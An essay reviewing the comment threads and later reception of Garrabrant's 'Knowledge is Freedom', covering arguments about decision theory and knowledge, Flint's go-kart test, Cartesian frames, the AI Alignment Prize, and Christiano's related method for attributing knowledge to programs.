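A commenter on *Knowledge is Freedom*, apologising for sounding naive, asked why Garrabrant defined knowledge by the actions it makes available. To this reader, he seemed to be straining to express knowledge in the terms of decision theory, which didn't look like a good fit.

### Should a theory of knowledge start from choice?

Garrabrant replied that he was confused about decision theory and that a new set of basic concepts might help. He also argued that decision theory has to come before epistemics, or at least at the same time. He gave the example of a world where people can use magic if and only if they believe they can. He wrote that someone living there should believe they can use magic, but can't believe it unless decision theory comes first.

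In a world where people have magic if and only if they believe they do, believers and nonbelievers are both right about themselves, so evidence can't settle what to believe. Someone who wants only accurate beliefs has no reason to prefer either state. The reason to believe is that magic is useful, which is the kind of reason people give for a choice.

A critic, apparently the user cousin_it, answered that decision theory is for situations where outcomes depend only on agents' decisions. If outcomes can also depend on agents' internal states, no decision theory can be optimal, because for any theory we can imagine a world that fines everyone who reasons by it, whatever they then do. Losing money in such a world doesn't show that the theory is flawed.

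That is correct about worlds that punish agents for the theory they use, but the magic world rewards an agent for holding a belief, however the agent came to hold it. Any theory could therefore recommend the belief if believing were one of the agent's options. The disagreement is about whether it can be an option, which Garrabrant's model leaves open. His policies assign actions to environments, so the magic example fits the model only if forming a belief counts as an action.

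The critic asked for other arguments, and Garrabrant gave four. One was about "spurious counterfactuals", which he thought arise when an agent has a proof of what it will do before it decides. In a standard example, an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note first proves that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in formal logic, because an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. An agent that acts on such statements takes the $5, which makes its proof correct. Garrabrant's definition suggests a way out, because an agent that is still free to take either note doesn't know which one it will take.

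He also thought that decision theory should justify a way of forming beliefs, as it does in the complete class theorems of statistics, which derive probabilities from a requirement on decisions. In simple cases, these theorems show that a decision rule is optimal for some assignment of probabilities if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some.

His third example was Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a woman is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first waking erased. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Garrabrant proposed banning the word "belief" and asking which gambles she should take, which the terms of the bet settle. If she pays a price p at every waking for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, she gains 1 − p on heads and loses 2p on tails,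 so she breaks even at p = 1/3. If she buys only one ticket per experiment, she breaks even at p = 1/2.

Garrabrant wrote that at some point we have to think about how to think about what to think about, and that this requires the decision system to influence the epistemics.

The critic said that the arguments from justification and from Sleeping Beauty "just sound like UDT" (updateless decision theory), in which an agent chooses the best overall policy in advance instead of the best action given what it has learned. Someone could therefore accept both arguments without redefining knowledge. But the critic called the other two arguments strong, and agreed that deciding which theorems to prove next is a great use of decision theory. One commenter joked about the potential recursion, since an agent that decides how to think may also have to decide how to decide.

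The agent with 28 policies is a small example of choosing what to think about, since it can work out a number's parity or its size but not both. Its set P represents this choice, which the closure test fails to capture. So this argument, one of the two that persuaded the critic, is a better reason for studying P than for making closure the test of knowledge.

Garrabrant later told another reader that he was making two claims. The first was that an agent should be built so that its decision system interacts with its epistemic system, or sits inside it, instead of acting on the output of a self-contained core. The second was the essay's suspicion that self-modelling agents can't be understood without decision theory. He now suggested that working on self-modelling agents and decision theory together could help with both.

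A later objection is that defining knowledge by action leaves out knowledge that nobody uses. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021), an independent researcher, considered defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. Flint's test uses a computer-driven go-kart. As the kart nears a right-hand bend, we replace it with a left-hand one. A kart that has built a model of the original bend now does worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend all along, and the size of the gap measures its knowledge. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well either way, so it has no knowledge by this test, even if it records everything its sensors detect.

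Flint's counterexample was a ship that maps a coast accurately and then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so by the test there was no knowledge, but Flint thought it strange to deny that there was any. Garrabrant's definition does better here because it concerns what an agent could do. If the crew could have steered by the map for even an hour, they had policies that depended on the coastline. An automatic vessel that can only draw maps is a harder case. It has a single policy, so by Garrabrant's definition it knows the coastline, but only in the trivial sense in which it knows everything else.

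In a comment under *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), an earlier post in the series, Flint explained why unused knowledge matters. Someone who learns that their robot vacuum is building a model of human psychology has reason to worry even if it never acts on the model. Garrabrant's definition covers a vacuum that could act on its model but doesn't. However, to apply the definition we must first establish what the vacuum could do, whereas Flint hoped to find out what a machine knows by looking directly at its internals.

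Flint also remarked that knowledge seems to make an agent *less* flexible. This doesn't contradict Garrabrant's title, because the two were measuring different things. Flint's test involves a kart that has already committed to one bend, while Garrabrant's policies cover every bend the kart might meet. A kart that can adjust its steering to the bend has more policies than one that can't, but it is also the one left steering for the wrong bend after a sudden swap.

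John Wentworth, commenting on Flint's post, described a model much closer to Garrabrant's. In it, a medieval smith chooses an action for every possible composition of the iron. Missing information is a constraint, like a limited budget, because the smith has to treat any two kinds of iron the same way if he can't tell them apart. A piece of paper removes this constraint if its symbols vary with the iron and the smith can act on them. Wentworth lists this constraint separately from the others, so a smith who promises never to follow some particular plan loses an option but no information. Garrabrant's P combines all the constraints, so such a promise can destroy knowledge under his definition.

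### Are the environments in the world or in the agent's head?

Another reader of *Knowledge is Freedom* thought things would "come together more" if facts sorted models in the agent's head instead of external worlds. The reader argued that models, unlike worlds, can be probabilistic, and that a proof can change which mathematics an agent needs to model as true without changing which mathematics is true. The suggestion concerns probability and proof, the two notions that Garrabrant had said he couldn't yet connect to his definition.

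Another comment agreed and extended the idea to the word "could", which Garrabrant had left undefined. It proposed that an agent could do whatever its underlying proof process can't rule out. Probabilities would then be a "caring function" over the remaining possibilities, which weights each by how much the agent cares about what happens in it.

Arithmetic gives a good reason to treat the environments as the agent's models rather than as real environments. Whether a particular large number is prime has the same answer in every real environment. Under Garrabrant's definition, every agent trivially knows a fact that is the same in every environment, so even an agent that had never heard of the number would know whether it is prime. If the environments are models, an agent that hasn't checked can have some in which the number is prime and some in which it isn't. It may then be unable to act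 differently in the two cases, and so not know whether the number is prime.

But if the environments are the agent's own models of the world, the test credits some mistaken agents with knowledge. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock fails Garrabrant's original test, because the clock would mislead them in other environments. If it has never occurred to them that the clock might have stopped, they pass the revised test, because acting on the clock is the same as acting on the time in every model they have. An agent that is certain of a falsehood also passes, since the question has the same answer in all its models.

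The proposal about "could" fits Garrabrant's thought that an agent that knows its action has already decided, since pushing green is no longer possible for an agent once it has proved that it will push red. But the proposal also makes freedom depend on how much the agent has proved. An agent that reasons quickly and works out its own behaviour early is left with one policy, and by the definition it then knows everything. The proposal does have the advantage that a proof process can be specified mathematically, while Garrabrant had given no such specification for "could".

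Garrabrant's 2020 theory of Cartesian frames allows both readings. A Cartesian frame adds a first-person perspective to a third-person set of possible worlds, which don't have to be in anyone's head. He wrote that we can think of the environment's options as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior".

### Does an agent with one option know everything?

Garrabrant had called it weird that an agent with a single available action trivially knows every fact. One commenter proposed considering whether an agent can *demonstrate* its knowledge, which an agent with only one action can't do. The commenter added a condition to closure. For any two answers to the question, there must be an environment with each answer and an available policy that acts differently in the two environments.

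The added condition makes no difference to an agent that has two constant policies, such as always red and always green. If its policies are closed, it can push red for one answer and green for every other, so it already meets the condition. The condition excludes the agent that can only push red.

The definition doesn't exclude a light sensor wired to the buttons, whose only policy is to push the red button when the sky is blue and the green button when it is grey. The sensor satisfies closure trivially because it has only one policy, and that policy acts differently in the two environments, so the sensor counts as knowing the colour of the sky. Some people would accept that, but it is an odd result for a definition that equates knowledge with freedom, because the sensor has no freedom of any kind.

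Worse, the same sensor counts as knowing the temperature. Suppose there are four environments, with a blue or grey sky and warm or cold air. The sensor pushes red when the sky is blue and the air is warm, and green when the sky is grey and the air is cold. These two environments differ in temperature and the sensor acts differently in them, which is all the condition requires. Yet the sensor doesn't count as knowing the sky colour and the temperature together, because it acts the same in "blue and warm" and "blue and cold". The repair therefore gives up the rule that an agent that knows two facts also knows their combination, and with it the information partition.

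A stricter repair would require the agent to have at least two options under each answer. This would exclude the sensor, but also an agent that sees the sky clearly, must push red when it is blue, and may push either button when it is grey.

By 2020 Garrabrant had stopped treating the result as a defect. Among his examples of Cartesian frames were a powerless bystander, who has no choices and leaves both weather and umbrella to the environment, and an all-powerful agent that chooses both. With four possible worlds there are sixteen sets of worlds that an agent might observe or control:

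| Agent | Agent's options | Environment's options | Sets it observes | Sets it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerless bystander | 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Umbrella carrier who sees the weather | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Umbrella carrier who can't see the weather | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All-powerful agent | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

The all-powerful agent observes only the two trivial sets, the empty set and the set of all worlds, which Garrabrant admitted is perhaps counterintuitive. In his theory, an agent observes whatever it can condition its choices on. The bystander trivially passes this test for every set, while the all-powerful agent fails it for any other set because it could falsify whatever it was conditioning on. We would expect the reverse if observing meant going to look, as in turning on the Weather Channel.

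This is consistent and keeps the theory simple, but in extreme cases it takes "observe" far from its ordinary meaning. The commenter's distinction between knowing something and being able to show it still seems worth making.

### Votes, a prize and a borrowed idea

The essay drew little attention. Seven posts and comments are listed as linking to *Knowledge is Freedom*, two of them about a prize and two by Rohin Shah. The earliest is a comment from the day Garrabrant posted the essay, under *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a post about specifying goals for AI systems. The commenter suspected that utility functions were the wrong concept for what humans want and that policies might serve better, then asked whether knowledge was another concept that needed reworking.

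Garrabrant thought more of the essay than LessWrong's voters did. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) had given him first prize in the opening round of their AI Alignment Prize for a post on what goes wrong when people optimise a proxy for a goal. He said that the prize had got him to finish that post, and that writing it had led to the others he had published since. When he entered the second round at the last minute in late March, he couldn't choose between four posts. *Knowledge is Freedom* had the lowest karma of the four, LessWrong's score from readers' votes, but he considered its insight the most important. His ranking of all four by importance was the reverse of their ranking by karma.

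Garrabrant offered several explanations. Perhaps he published only things that were either good ideas or good explanations, so his posts with better ideas tended to be explained less well. Important insights might take more background to follow, or he might be excited by whatever was newest to him. It might also have been noise. One reader replied that they had voted for three of the four posts, including this one, because those three set out concepts, which are easier to endorse than advice.

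The judges accepted all four as his entry. In April, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave him the second prize of $4,000, out of 37 entries.

Paul Christiano, who had funded that round, used the idea in January 2019 while studying proposals for supervising powerful AI systems with large teams of humans, or with debates that a human judges. He wanted to know whether such a system could be better informed than any simpler computation, so he needed a way to say what a computation believes. He listed several. We can ask it questions, if it answers them. We can treat it as trying to achieve something and work out which beliefs would make sense of its behaviour. For example, a chess program's moves might suggest that it values a pawn at three tempi (turns). Or we can ask how its behaviour depends on the facts.

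Christiano illustrated this last method with a program that outputs 1 when given 113327. If it would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can conclude that the program "knows" the number is prime. If it only *probably* would have output 0, we might say it knows the number is probably prime. Christiano pointed readers to "knowledge is freedom" as a related idea, and said he didn't know whether the method could be made precise. Because 113327 is prime, the method requires us to say what a program would do if a truth of arithmetic were false.

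Christiano adopted Garrabrant's link between knowledge and behaviour but not the closure condition. His program has one fixed way of responding, so under Garrabrant's definition it would trivially know every fact. Christiano tests only whether the output depends on the fact, which suits a computation that has no options to combine. He also didn't use Garrabrant's definition to compare how much two systems know. He wrote that he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", and compared the systems' beliefs instead.
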